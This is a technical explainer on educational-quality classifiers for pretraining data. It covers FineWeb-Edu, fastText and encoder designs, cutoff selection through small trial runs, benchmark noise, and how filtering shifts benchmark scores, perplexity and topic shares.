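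Chunking takes more compute, because the classifier has to process the whole corpus. The classifier was also trained on the beginnings of pages, so chunks from later in a page are unlike the text it has seen. A chunk from the middle of a lesson, for example, may lack the title and introduction that helped similar lessons score highly. A developer who plans to score chunks would do better to have the grader grade chunks as well.

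Long pages do not seem to suffer overall from the limit. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Ultra-FineWeb* that documents in FineWeb-Edu are longer on average than those in FineWeb. They suspect that language models give longer texts higher grades and that classifiers learn this preference from the grades. The classifier can detect that a page is very short, but it cannot distinguish a page of 1,000 tokens from one of 10,000, so part of the effect must come from features that the openings of long pages share. The explanation may not be general, because in Chinese the documents selected by Wang and colleagues' own classifier were the longest on average, even though they had trained it on a mixture of sources to make it depend less on such preferences.

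### Fine-tuned encoders and fastText

Hugging Face left the embedding model unchanged. A developer can also fine-tune it, so that the embedding changes to reflect whatever helps predict the grade. Training then takes more computing, but scoring the corpus takes the same amount as before because the model is no larger.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, did this for French medical web pages. They adapted FineWeb-Edu's scale to medical education and fine-tuned a French text encoder in two stages, first on many grades from a smaller language model and then on better grades from a larger one. The first stage gives the encoder plenty of examples, and the second corrects it. They put the saving over grading the whole corpus with a language model at about a factor of ten. This is much less than the figures for FineWeb-Edu suggest, which shows how much the saving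 depends on the sizes of the two models and the length of the prompt.

FastText is an older and much simpler kind of classifier. It has a list of numbers for each word and each short sequence of words, averages the lists for everything on the page, and applies a linear formula to the average. Its score can reflect that a page uses phrases like "for example" and "is defined as" more often than "free delivery". But it captures word order only within those short sequences, so the score can't reflect how an argument develops or whether a paragraph contradicts the one before.

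Wang and colleagues calculated that fastText could score 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs. They compared this with 6,000 hours for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but that figure is in H100-hours, while the fastText figure amounts to 80,000 CPU-hours. FastText is therefore cheaper if an H100 costs more than about 13 times as much per hour as a CPU, and it usually costs far more than that. FastText also has no 512-token limit and needs no GPUs, which developers may prefer to keep for training.

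Wang and colleagues' classifier differs from Hugging Face's in its training data as well as its design. It learned from 600,000 examples, half positive and half negative. The positives included pages that language models had graded above 4, as well as textbooks, synthetic lessons, and questions with answers. The negatives were mostly unfiltered web text. The classifier estimates the probability that a page belongs with the positives, and Wang and colleagues keep the page if this is above the default of 0.5, so they didn't have to tune a cutoff. The classifier uses sequences of up to three tokens and ignores any token that occurred fewer than five times. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a model small enough to run on phones and laptops, describes using the same filter in a training run of 8.3 trillion tokens. Its developers chose fastText partly because a classifier that needs little compute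 let them try more versions.

Wang and colleagues tested their selection by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. The average over nine English benchmarks was 42.3 with unfiltered FineWeb, 44.6 with FineWeb-Edu and 45.9 with their own selection. This is good evidence that fastText can work as the classifier, but not that it is better than an embedding model, because the training examples also differed. Their first version of the fastText classifier reached 44.8, about the same as FineWeb-Edu. The rest of the gain came after they used that version to clean up the training examples for a second one.

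A developer can also use both kinds in turn. Li and colleagues ran fastText first, then ran a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer text encoder, on the roughly 266 million documents that remained. ModernBERT takes 50 times as much compute per document. If one document in ten reaches it, the two classifiers together use an average of 6 times as much compute per document as fastText alone, compared with 50 times if ModernBERT scored every document by itself.

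Li and colleagues were also unusually clear about which errors they could tolerate. They wanted a corpus with nothing above fifth-grade level, so they tuned the whole pipeline for precision. On a test set of school texts with known grade levels, it let through none of the advanced material and only about 35% of the elementary material. Losing that much suitable text would be very wasteful for a general pretraining corpus, but they had enough text to discard most of it.

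### A more accurate classifier may not select better text

Some evidence suggests that it is a mistake to choose between these designs by comparing their accuracy on held-out grades. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to rank ten million web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. They trained several classifiers to predict whether a document was in the top tenth of that ranking, used each to select 10% of the tokens in a much larger crawl, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection for 140 billion tokens.

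| Classifier | Validation accuracy | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 75.4% | 62.2 |
| Language model, 85 million parameters | 79.8% | 61.8 |
| Language model, 302 million parameters | 82.4% | 61.6 |

The benchmark averages fall slightly as classifier accuracy rises, but the differences are too small to show that accuracy does harm. Two other classifiers, trained by regression, gave averages in the same range, 61.5 and 61.9. A model trained on unfiltered text scored 56.0, so even the least accurate classifier gave the full benefit of filtering, and seven more points of accuracy produced no measurable improvement on the benchmarks.

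These classifiers were trained to imitate a similarity ranking, not a grader's points, so the result may not apply exactly to a filter like FineWeb-Edu's, but there are reasons to expect it to hold at least roughly. Most of a classifier's errors involve pages near the cutoff, as Hugging Face's counts show, and swapping one borderline page for another makes little difference to the corpus. The labels are also only a stand-in for usefulness, so a more accurate classifier may partly be learning grader habits that have no value for training, such as giving higher scores to pages with bullet points.

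Mizrahi and colleagues also found that two of the filters they compared agreed on only 32% of the documents in their top tenth, yet models trained on the two selections had nearly identical average scores. One of these filters agreed more closely with a third, on 47% of the documents, but that pair produced models with different strengths. Evidently, many different tenths of the web are about equally good to train on, so low agreement with the grader need not mean a worse dataset.

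Accuracy can also mislead because it depends on how easy the labels are to tell apart. Mizrahi and colleagues trained one fastText classifier to tell benchmark questions from ordinary web pages. It was right 99.5% of the time, because the two hardly resemble each other, but the text it selected gave an average of 59.7. Text selected by another classifier, which had an accuracy of 75.6% on the harder task of predicting the ranking, gave 62.3. The two accuracies cannot be compared directly because they belong to different tasks, but a developer who has only the percentages could mistake the first classifier for the better one.

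The choice of embedding model also seems to matter little. Mizrahi and colleagues tried four for the similarity ranking, and the benchmark averages ranged from 60.1 to 62.5. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the lowest average. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found only modest differences between two embedding models for multilingual text.

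The validation score is still useful for catching faults. A very low score is a sign of a problem such as scrambled labels or text in the wrong format, and checking it takes very little compute. Once the score is no longer very low, a developer probably gains more from improving the examples than from using a larger classifier. Wang and colleagues reached that conclusion after they retrained their classifier on its own predictions for a third time and the benchmark average went from 45.9 to 45.7. They judged each version by training a language model on the text it selected. A full trial run of this kind, with a one-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, takes about 1,200 GPU-hours. Scoring all of FineWeb with Hugging Face's classifier takes as much compute as five such runs.

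## How the cutoff is chosen with small training runs

The classifier's scores rank the pages, but the developer still has to choose a cutoff. Usually, the developer builds one dataset per candidate cutoff, trains the same small model on an equal number of tokens from each, and picks the cutoff that gives the highest average benchmark score.

Testing five cutoffs with two training runs each would take about 3,100 H100 GPU-hours, if each run used as much compute as the ones Hugging Face did to compare Common Crawl snapshots. Hugging Face trained 192 models of about 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens each, which took more than 60,000 GPU-hours, or a little over 300 per model.

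### FineWeb-Edu's sweep

Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models for 28 billion tokens each, on versions of FineWeb that kept only pages scoring at or above a whole-number cutoff. A cutoff of 3 gave the best average benchmark score, and they describe it as the best trade-off between benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and others such as HellaSwag. Hugging Face's web report adds that higher cutoffs further improved results on knowledge and reasoning but significantly lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA. Both publications show the results only in charts, so it is hard to tell exactly how far 3 was ahead of the neighbouring cutoffs.

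The two accounts also differ, and may describe separate sweeps. The web report describes a 1.82-billion-parameter model trained on 8 billion tokens, all from one early 2024 snapshot, and warns that the snapshot might not represent the whole dataset. The warning matters because Hugging Face found large differences in quality between snapshots, and this one also supplied the pages used to train the classifier.

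A single snapshot of FineWeb is also small, averaging about 156 billion tokens. A cutoff of 3 would leave around 12 billion, enough for an 8-billion-token run. A cutoff of 4 keeps about 1% of pages, perhaps 2 billion tokens, so the same run would have needed several passes through the text. Hugging Face describes its trial runs in general as single-pass, so it is unclear whether this one repeated text. If it did, the repetition might explain part of the drop on HellaSwag and PIQA.

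Hugging Face then checked the chosen cutoff with a run of 350 billion tokens from all snapshots, and the findings held except for a slight loss on HellaSwag. That run compared a cutoff of 3 with unfiltered FineWeb, not with cutoffs of 2 or 4. IBM researchers have since published figures for cutoffs of 2 and 3 in *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025). They trained three 1.4-billion-parameter models on each dataset, using a different random sample of 350 billion tokens for each model. The ± values are standard deviations across the three models.

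| Training text | Size of dataset | Average of 11 benchmarks | Average of 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, no educational filter | 15T tokens | 56.26 ± 0.14 | 47.33 ± 0.30 |
| Cutoff of 2 | 5.4T tokens | 57.36 ± 0.19 | 48.16 ± 0.29 |
| Cutoff of 3 | 1.3T tokens | 58.44 ± 0.14 | 48.91 ± 0.13 |

The first set consists of benchmarks on which small models give steady, above-chance results. Each step up in the cutoff adds about 1.1 points on these benchmarks and about 0.8 on the wider set. This supports a cutoff of 3 over 2 for a run of this length, but the comparison did not include 4.

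### One point, four times the data

Raising the cutoff from 2 to 3 shrinks the dataset from 5.4 trillion to 1.3 trillion tokens. Hugging Face released both versions because the larger one also did well and keeps much more text. A developer who needs 3 trillion tokens would find one version too small and the other nearly twice as large as necessary.

The classifier outputs decimals, so the cutoff could also fall between 2 and 3. Because scores are rounded, those cutoffs correspond to raw outputs of 1.5 and 2.5. If the dataset shrinks at a constant percentage rate between those points, a raw cutoff of 2.0 would leave about 2.6 trillion tokens. The sweep tested only whole-number cutoffs, and 3 did best among them. A raw cutoff of 2.2 or 2.8 might have done better than 2.5.

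### A score, a share or a budget

FineWeb-Edu's cutoff is a fixed score. A developer can instead keep a fixed share of the corpus, such as the top 10% of documents. This doesn't require sorting every document. As *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* describes the procedure, the developer scores a sample and estimates C(s), the share of documents with a score of s or less. To keep the top fraction k, the developer then keeps each document x whose score s(x) satisfies

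C(s(x)) ≥ 1 − k

For the top 10%, k is 0.1, so a document must score at least as high as 90% of the sample. Because k is a share of documents, the top 10% will contain more than 10% of the tokens if high-scoring documents are longer than average.

A third option is to start from the number of tokens the training run needs and take the best-scoring documents until that number is reached. Similarly, Emami Gohari and colleagues set the cutoffs of their two quality classifiers so that about 10 trillion tokens of FineWeb remained, the amount they wanted for the long first stage of training. They considered FineWeb-Edu too small for that stage. They used trial runs to choose among ways of combining their filters that met the 10-trillion-token target.

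All three rules can select exactly the same pages from one corpus and then diverge when the corpus changes. Take an invented pool of 1,000 pages, each 1,000 tokens long:

| Score | Pages in the original pool | Pages from added school and university sites |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 or more | 30 | 120 |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | 70 | 130 |
| 2.5 to 2.9 | 150 | 100 |
| 2.0 to 2.4 | 250 | 100 |
| Below 2.0 | 500 | 50 |

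In the original pool, a cutoff of 3.0, a top-10% rule and a budget of 100,000 tokens all select the same 100 pages. The developer then adds either the 500 pages from school and university sites or 1,000 pages of spam, all scoring below 2.0.

| Rule | Original pool | With school and university pages | With spam instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 3.0 | 100 pages | 350 pages | 100 pages |
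| Top 10% of pages | 100 pages | 150 pages, all 3.5 or more | 200 pages, half of them below 3.0 |
| 100,000 tokens | 100 pages | 100 pages, all 3.5 or more | 100 pages |

With a fixed score, the quality standard stays the same while the amount of selected text varies. This suits a developer who wants new snapshots to match old ones, provided that the classifier stays the same, since another classifier may use the scale differently. A fixed share is the easiest to carry over to a new classifier, but it admits worse pages when someone adds spam to the pool. A budget guarantees enough text for the planned run, but the standard rises and falls with the quality of the pool, and the developer won't notice a fall without checking the score of the lowest-scoring page admitted.

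A result from one kind of cutoff therefore does not transfer directly to another. A developer who reads that a cutoff of 3 was best for FineWeb could use the same score on a different crawl or keep the top 8% of that crawl, and the two choices could produce quite different datasets.

### IMU-1: a cutoff for each source and stage

A single developer can also use several cutoffs. *IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a 430-million-parameter model trained on 72 billion tokens in three stages of 29, 28 and 14 billion. Grigorev, an independent researcher, set a decimal cutoff for each of several sources and raised it from stage to stage.

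| Source | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-edu (web pages) | 2.75 | 3.2 | not used |
| Cosmopedia (synthetic textbooks) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| FineMath (mathematics) | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.25 |
| Stack-edu (code) | 3.75 | 4.1 | 4.25 |
| FinePDFs (PDF documents) | 1.75 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

A document has to score above the number shown to be kept. The cutoffs vary so much between sources partly because more than one classifier produced the scores. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored the web pages and synthetic textbooks, and another scored the code, so 3.75 for code is not necessarily a higher standard than 2.75 for web pages. It is harder to explain why synthetic textbooks have a lower cutoff than web pages, since the same classifier scored both.

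Raising the cutoffs late in training is one way to avoid the trade-off between quality and quantity. The model first trains on a broad supply of text, and the developer saves the small, strictly filtered selection for a stage too short to exhaust it. Grigorev's pool of web text shrank from 27 billion tokens in the first stage to 5.1 billion in the second, and the total across all sources fell from 75.1 billion to 46.6 billion and then to 13.3 billion in the third. These figures do not isolate the effect of the cutoffs, because Grigorev also changed the mix of sources. The pool of synthetic textbooks grew in the second stage despite the higher cutoff.

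The average over five benchmarks rose from 46.1 after the first stage to 52.2 after the second and 56.0 after the third. More training would probably have produced some rise at any cutoff. Grigorev also lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters) during the second stage, and in the third added instructions and answers and dropped documents of 4,000 characters or fewer. Grigorev used the trial runs to test the architecture, training algorithm and learning-rate schedule, but not the cutoffs. IMU-1 is therefore a good example of how a developer can set staged cutoffs, but it provides no evidence that a cutoff of 3.2 is better than 2.75.

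### Separating the cutoff from chance

Two models trained on the same dataset will get different scores because they start from different random parameters and read different samples in a different order. In their trial runs, Penedo and colleagues generally trained two models per dataset version, with different samples and starting parameters, and averaged the scores. They do not say whether they did this for the cutoff sweep.

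Averages over many benchmarks vary fairly little between runs. In Emami Gohari and colleagues' test, a cutoff of 3 beat a cutoff of 2 by 1.08 points on the 11 benchmarks. Given the standard deviations they report, two single runs would typically differ by about a quarter of a point by chance alone, so one run per cutoff would very probably have put 3 ahead. On the 20 benchmarks the gap was smaller and the noise greater, but one run per cutoff would still rarely have put 2 ahead.

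Single benchmarks are much less reliable. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models three times on each of 25 corpora. For some corpora, scores on most tasks had standard deviations of up to 2 points between runs. With a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs on the same corpus would differ by at least 2 points about half the time. Many runs would be needed to show that a stricter cutoff lowers the PIQA score by one point.

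Part of the noise comes from the benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues shortened the longer ones to 1,000 questions to save time. If a model gets 40% of 1,000 questions right, the sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models all answer the same questions. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found benchmark results much noisier than prediction error and attributed this to the small number of questions.

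*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell which benchmarks are worth using. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores on a benchmark, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by its average. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise correlated at 0.79 with how often small models ranked two corpora in the same order as large ones. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this as well. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, a one-billion-parameter model's score varied by up to 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints, so the result depended on when training stopped. Averaging the scores of several checkpoints reduces this noise without further training.

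HellaSwag matters most here because it is a main reason for not setting the cutoff above 3. Penedo and colleagues count it among their benchmarks with the highest signal-to-noise ratio. Heineman and colleagues found that its scores are steady, but that models trained on different corpora score very close together. The two teams compared different sets of corpora, which may explain the disagreement. A small loss on HellaSwag can be real if the scores are steady enough, but it is easy to miss in a short run.

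### What goes into the average

Penedo and colleagues selected benchmarks on which repeated runs agreed, scores rose steadily during training, and models of this size did better than chance. These criteria are sensible, but they don't determine how much each ability should count. Their list has five commonsense benchmarks and three knowledge benchmarks, so a plain average gives commonsense more weight.

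In an invented example, raising the cutoff from 3 to 4 adds 2 points on each of the three knowledge benchmarks, lowers HellaSwag and PIQA by 4 points each, and leaves the other three unchanged. The average over all eight falls by 0.25, so the developer would choose 3. If the developer instead averages each family first and weights the two families equally, the same models favor 4, because knowledge rises by 2 points and the other family falls by 1.6, which raises the overall average by 0.2. A developer building a tutoring system and one building a general chatbot could reasonably interpret the same results differently, so the separate benchmark scores are more useful than the winning cutoff.

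### Do small models pick the same winner?

Magnusson and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI ran the most extensive public test of whether small training runs predict which of two corpora is better for training a larger model. They trained 1,050 models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters, on 25 corpora. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they checked whether the small models' results favored the same corpus as the one-billion-parameter models' results. The results at 150 million parameters matched for about 80% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

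Four of the 25 corpora came from running FineWeb-Edu's classifier over another web corpus, DCLM-Baseline, with cutoffs of 2, 3, the top 3% and the top 10%. But most pairs of corpora, such as C4 and a mixture of code, Reddit posts and papers, differ in much more than a cutoff. Corpora made with neighbouring cutoffs share much of their text, and models trained on them will usually score closer together. The 80% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a cutoff sweep.

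Small models predicted how corpora would rank on ARC and MMLU with far less compute than on HellaSwag, and most other tasks, including PIQA, were even less predictable. In a sweep like FineWeb-Edu's, the gains on knowledge benchmarks are therefore easier to establish than the losses on HellaSwag and PIQA. A developer who relies on a very small model could miss those losses and choose too strict a cutoff.

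One remedy is to change what the trial run measures. Accuracy measures only whether the model ranked the right answer first. Magnusson and colleagues also recorded the probability it assigned to the right answer, which can rise well before the model starts to get the question right. With such measures, they could predict the better corpus in over 80% of pairs on several benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, using 0.01% of the large model's computing. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests ways to rank corpora without running the benchmarks, because small models' accuracy is noisy or no better than chance. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used prediction error on the tasks instead of accuracy, and found that changes in training data affected models of 57 million and 760 million parameters in much the same way, although the small ones used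 175 times less computing.

The training settings of a small run can matter as much as its size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM and on a version of it with stricter removal of repetitive text. DCLM gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. Penedo and colleagues, like most developers, used a single learning rate for all their trial runs, whereas the team that trains the final model will usually tune the learning rate to the dataset.

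A simplified calculation for a single training step suggests why the order can flip. If η is the learning rate, the change in error on a set of test text is approximately

−η (g_test · g_train) + (η²/2) g_trainᵀ H g_train

Here g_train and g_test are the gradients, the directions in which the error on the training text and on the test text rises fastest, and H describes how the test error curves. The first term is the benefit of the step, which is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. The second term depends on the curvature and can cancel the benefit. Making the learning rate η ten times larger increases the first term tenfold and the second a hundredfold, so a dataset that does better than another at a low learning rate can do worse at a higher one.

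Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than normal for trial runs. They ranked 23 datasets using small models, then compared the rankings with those from larger models tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when the small models used normal learning rates and above 0.92 when they used low ones. The largest of these models had only about a billion parameters. The method also mostly favors text that resembles the test text, which in their main comparison was The Pile, a mixture of web pages, papers, code and other sources. The choice of test text could therefore decide the result of a cutoff sweep, much as the choice of benchmarks does.

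Small training runs would not help in choosing a cutoff for larger ones if the best cutoff changes with scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that larger training runs did best with looser filtering, while *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found no clear trend.

### Short runs never run out of text

A trial run of 28 billion tokens uses about 2% of FineWeb-Edu. It doesn't need to repeat pages at a cutoff of 3, or at 4 if it draws on all the snapshots, so the sweep measures how good the pages are but not whether there are enough of them for a longer run. A run of 15 trillion tokens would go through the 1.3 trillion tokens left at a cutoff of 3 about eleven and a half times, compared with fewer than three times at a cutoff of 2. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* deliberately excludes repetition to study quality alone. That is reasonable for research,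 but a developer planning a long run has to account for repetition.

Near-copies of pages in the corpus are just as hard to detect in a short run. As an extreme case, Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every page occurs 100 times. In a random sample of one billion tokens, nearly every page was still unique. In a sample of one trillion, most pages occurred several times, usually up to eight. The duplication would therefore barely show in a 28-billion-token trial run, though it would affect the full-length run throughout.

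One correction is to shrink the data supply in proportion to the training run. A 28-billion-token trial would then draw on only 2.4 billion tokens at a cutoff of 3, to imitate eleven and a half passes, and on about 10 billion at a cutoff of 2. But a random sample that small would lose most of the near-copies, and a small model may not react to repeated text as a large one does. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested only single-pass training and leave the design of trial runs with repeated data as an open problem.

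## Which benchmarks rise and which fall

Filtering for educational value reliably raises scores on exam-like tests of science and general knowledge. Scores on tests of everyday situations change less, and some fall. An average over both kinds of test can stay the same even when the model changes a good deal.

### FineWeb-Edu against unfiltered FineWeb

In their main comparison, Penedo and colleagues trained one 1.71-billion-parameter model on FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu, each for 350 billion tokens. The filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. Blind guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance grew by about half on both benchmarks, from 8 points to 12 on MMLU and from 21 to 32 on ARC.

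The model also reached a given MMLU score with far fewer tokens. It scored 33.6% after 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. A model trained on Matrix, which did best on MMLU among the other public web datasets compared, needed about 300 billion tokens to reach the same score.

OpenBookQA also improved. Penedo and colleagues report that the average of their eight benchmarks rose by approximately 2%. If that means percentage points, and the eight count equally, the combined 15-point gain on MMLU and ARC accounts for almost all of it, raising the average by 1.9 points. The changes on the other six must then sum to roughly zero. Since OpenBookQA rose, at least one of the other five probably fell, and Hugging Face's web report does mention a slight loss on HellaSwag.

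Emami Gohari and colleagues at IBM found a similar pattern with a looser filter. They grouped 20 benchmarks by type and compared 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb with models trained on the version filtered with a cutoff of 2.

| Type of benchmark | FineWeb | Cutoff of 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 39.0 | 42.2 | +3.2 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 26.2 | 27.3 | +1.1 |
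| Reading comprehension | 62.7 | 63.3 | +0.6 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 45.2 | 45.3 | +0.1 |
| Language understanding | 47.6 | 47.2 | −0.4 |

The world-knowledge group includes ARC, and the language-understanding group includes HellaSwag and WinoGrande. At a cutoff of 2, the filter does very little harm, perhaps because it keeps more than a third of FineWeb's tokens. On the 11 benchmarks that give steady results, models trained on text filtered at this cutoff beat those trained on unfiltered text by 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 0.9 at 7 billion, close to the 1.1-point gain at the smallest size.

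### A cutoff of 2 against a cutoff of 3

Su and colleagues at Nvidia compared the two published versions of FineWeb-Edu on a larger scale, training an 8-billion-parameter model on each for a trillion tokens. The FineWeb-Edu version being tested supplied 73% of the training text. The other 27% was the same for both models and consisted of code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia.

| Benchmark | Cutoff of 2 | Cutoff of 3 | Change |
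|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 25.5 | 30.0 | +4.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.7 | 48.0 | +3.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.9 | 73.6 | +1.7 |
| RACE | 36.8 | 38.0 | +1.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 44.4 | +0.6 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.9 | +0.5 |
| Social IQA | 45.2 | 43.5 | −1.7 |
| WinoGrande | 67.0 | 64.6 | −2.4 |
| PIQA | 79.5 | 76.4 | −3.1 |
| HellaSwag | 75.4 | 70.7 | −4.7 |
| Average | 53.2 | 53.2 | 0.0 |

RACE has reading comprehension questions from school exams, Social IQA has questions about social situations, and CommonsenseQA has five-choice questions about everyday life. The gains add up to 11.8 points and the losses to 11.9, so the average barely changes.

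Some of these changes are probably chance. Su and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between repeated runs, but *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, by Mizrahi and colleagues, provides a rough guide. Across ten 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same dataset with different starting parameters and data order, the standard deviation was 0.18 points on HellaSwag, 0.44 on PIQA, 0.49 on ARC-Easy, 0.85 on ARC-Challenge, 1.10 on MMLU and 1.15 on WinoGrande. The difference between two single runs varies about 1.4 times as much as one run's score. By that standard, the losses on HellaSwag and PIQA are far too large to be chance, and the gains on ARC are probably real. The WinoGrande loss may not be real, and the MMLU gain is easily small enough to be chance.

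The CommonsenseQA gain warrants more caution than its size suggests, because guessing scores 20% on a five-choice test and neither model did much better. Su and colleagues' other models of the same size, trained for the same number of tokens on other text, scored as high as 56.8%.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff, because the two datasets contain different amounts of unique text. Su and colleagues estimate that without near-duplicates, the looser version (cutoff of 2) has about 1.1 trillion tokens and the stricter one (cutoff of 3) has 0.2 trillion. Each run drew about 730 billion tokens from its dataset, which is less than the unique text in the looser version but more than three times the unique text in the stricter one. Repetition may have lowered the stricter version's scores on every benchmark, in which case the table understates its gains and overstates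 its losses.

Nvidia's comparison of graders supports this suspicion. Su and colleagues ran FineWeb-Edu's classifier over 13 Common Crawl snapshots that they had prepared and deduplicated themselves. A model trained on the resulting data scored 74.9 on HellaSwag and 78.8 on PIQA, compared with 70.7 and 76.4 for a model of the same size trained on the published dataset. It also scored 12.5 points higher on MMLU. Both datasets used the same classifier and cutoff, so most of these differences must come from the snapshots and how Nvidia prepared them. Without a run at a cutoff of 2 on the same snapshots, it is hard to say how much of the HellaSwag loss would remain.

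### FineWeb-Edu against DCLM

A comparison with DCLM-Baseline (usually called DCLM), another strictly filtered web dataset, helps separate the effect of educational grading from that of filtering in general. DCLM contains 3.8 trillion tokens. Its developers selected the text without a grader, using a fastText classifier whose positive training examples were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

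*SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small open language model, compares models trained on 350 billion tokens of either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu model scored higher on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, while the DCLM model scored higher on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. The report links this difference to DCLM's more varied and conversational text. A model trained on a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched the better of the two on most of these tests.

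Su and colleagues ran both classifiers over their own 13 snapshots, which removes differences in how the two teams had prepared their web pages.

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu's classifier | DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 76.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50.1 | 49.2 |
| MMLU | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.0 | 45.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| HellaSwag | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| PIQA | 78.8 | 80.8 |
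| WinoGrande | 67.3 | 70.2 |

The educational filter stays slightly ahead on ARC and behind on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, but it no longer leads on MMLU or OpenBookQA. With the published datasets, the MMLU result reversed, with DCLM scoring 53.4 and FineWeb-Edu 42.9. Repetition may explain much of that gap, because DCLM has about a trillion unique tokens. Still, the finding that educational filtering is the best choice for MMLU seems to hold mainly for short runs with small models. Both teams found that the filter is weak on benchmarks about everyday situations.

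### Which text becomes harder to predict

Benchmarks cover a small part of what a model might read or write. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts any text, whether or not someone has written questions about it. If the model gives the i-th token a probability pᵢ, based on the tokens before it, the perplexity over N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, so the useful comparison is between two models on the same text.

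Penedo and colleagues measured the perplexity of their models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu on Paloma, a collection of test texts from many sources. The table lists some of the results.

| Test text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 | +133% |
| Tweets in the "white" comparison group | 98.5 | 192.4 | +95% |
| Common Crawl pages | 14.5 | 18.3 | +26% |
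| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +25% |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 | +8% |
| Code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 | −7% |
| Scientific papers (peS2o) | 12.2 | 10.2 | −16% |
| arXiv papers | 32.3 | 23.4 | −28% |

The largest changes by far are on Twitter. Perplexity on African American English tweets is 2.5 times as high as on the comparison group for the unfiltered model, and the filter widens the gap to 3 times. A developer who judges a cutoff by exam scores would miss this. The wider gap is a good reason to test directly how well a finished model answers people who write in this dialect, since perplexity doesn't measure that.

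FineWeb-Edu fits Wikipedia better on balance, as Penedo and colleagues say, but not in every subject. The model trained on it had lower perplexity than the model trained on unfiltered data in 30 of the 49 Wikipedia categories they list. Filtering lowered perplexity from 12.7 to 9.9 on mathematics and logic and from 12.7 to 10.2 on biology, but raised it from 11.3 to 14.7 on sport and from 13.7 to 19.0 on arts and entertainment. All of these categories contain encyclopedia articles in much the same style, so the filter must change which subjects the model learns about as well as which styles of writing.

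Each dataset has an advantage on test text that resembles it. Penedo and colleagues left overlaps between the training and test text in place because they wanted to measure coverage. FineWeb comes from Common Crawl, and as expected, the model trained on it predicts Common Crawl pages better. The losses on Reddit and Twitter are more informative because neither dataset was built to imitate those sites.

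### Topics that grow and shrink

The change in subjects is also visible in the datasets. Penedo and colleagues embedded 50,000 pages from each one and used a clustering algorithm to find the 100 densest groups of similar pages. They then had Llama 3.1 label each group and compared each group's share of the two datasets.

Pages on education, learning and teaching take up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, as do pages on history, culture and politics. FineWeb-Edu has smaller shares of pages on business, finance and law, on film and theatre, and on places, travel and real estate.

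These are shares of the dataset, so even topics whose share grows lose most of their text. Suppose, with invented figures, that history and travel each make up 5% of FineWeb, or 750 billion tokens. The cutoff of 3 keeps about 8% of all tokens. If it keeps 16% of the history text, history's share doubles to about 10%, but only 120 billion tokens remain. If it keeps 3% of the travel text, travel's share falls to about 2%, and 22 billion tokens remain. A training run of 350 billion tokens on the filtered data would include about twice as much history text as one on unfiltered FineWeb, and less than half as much travel text.

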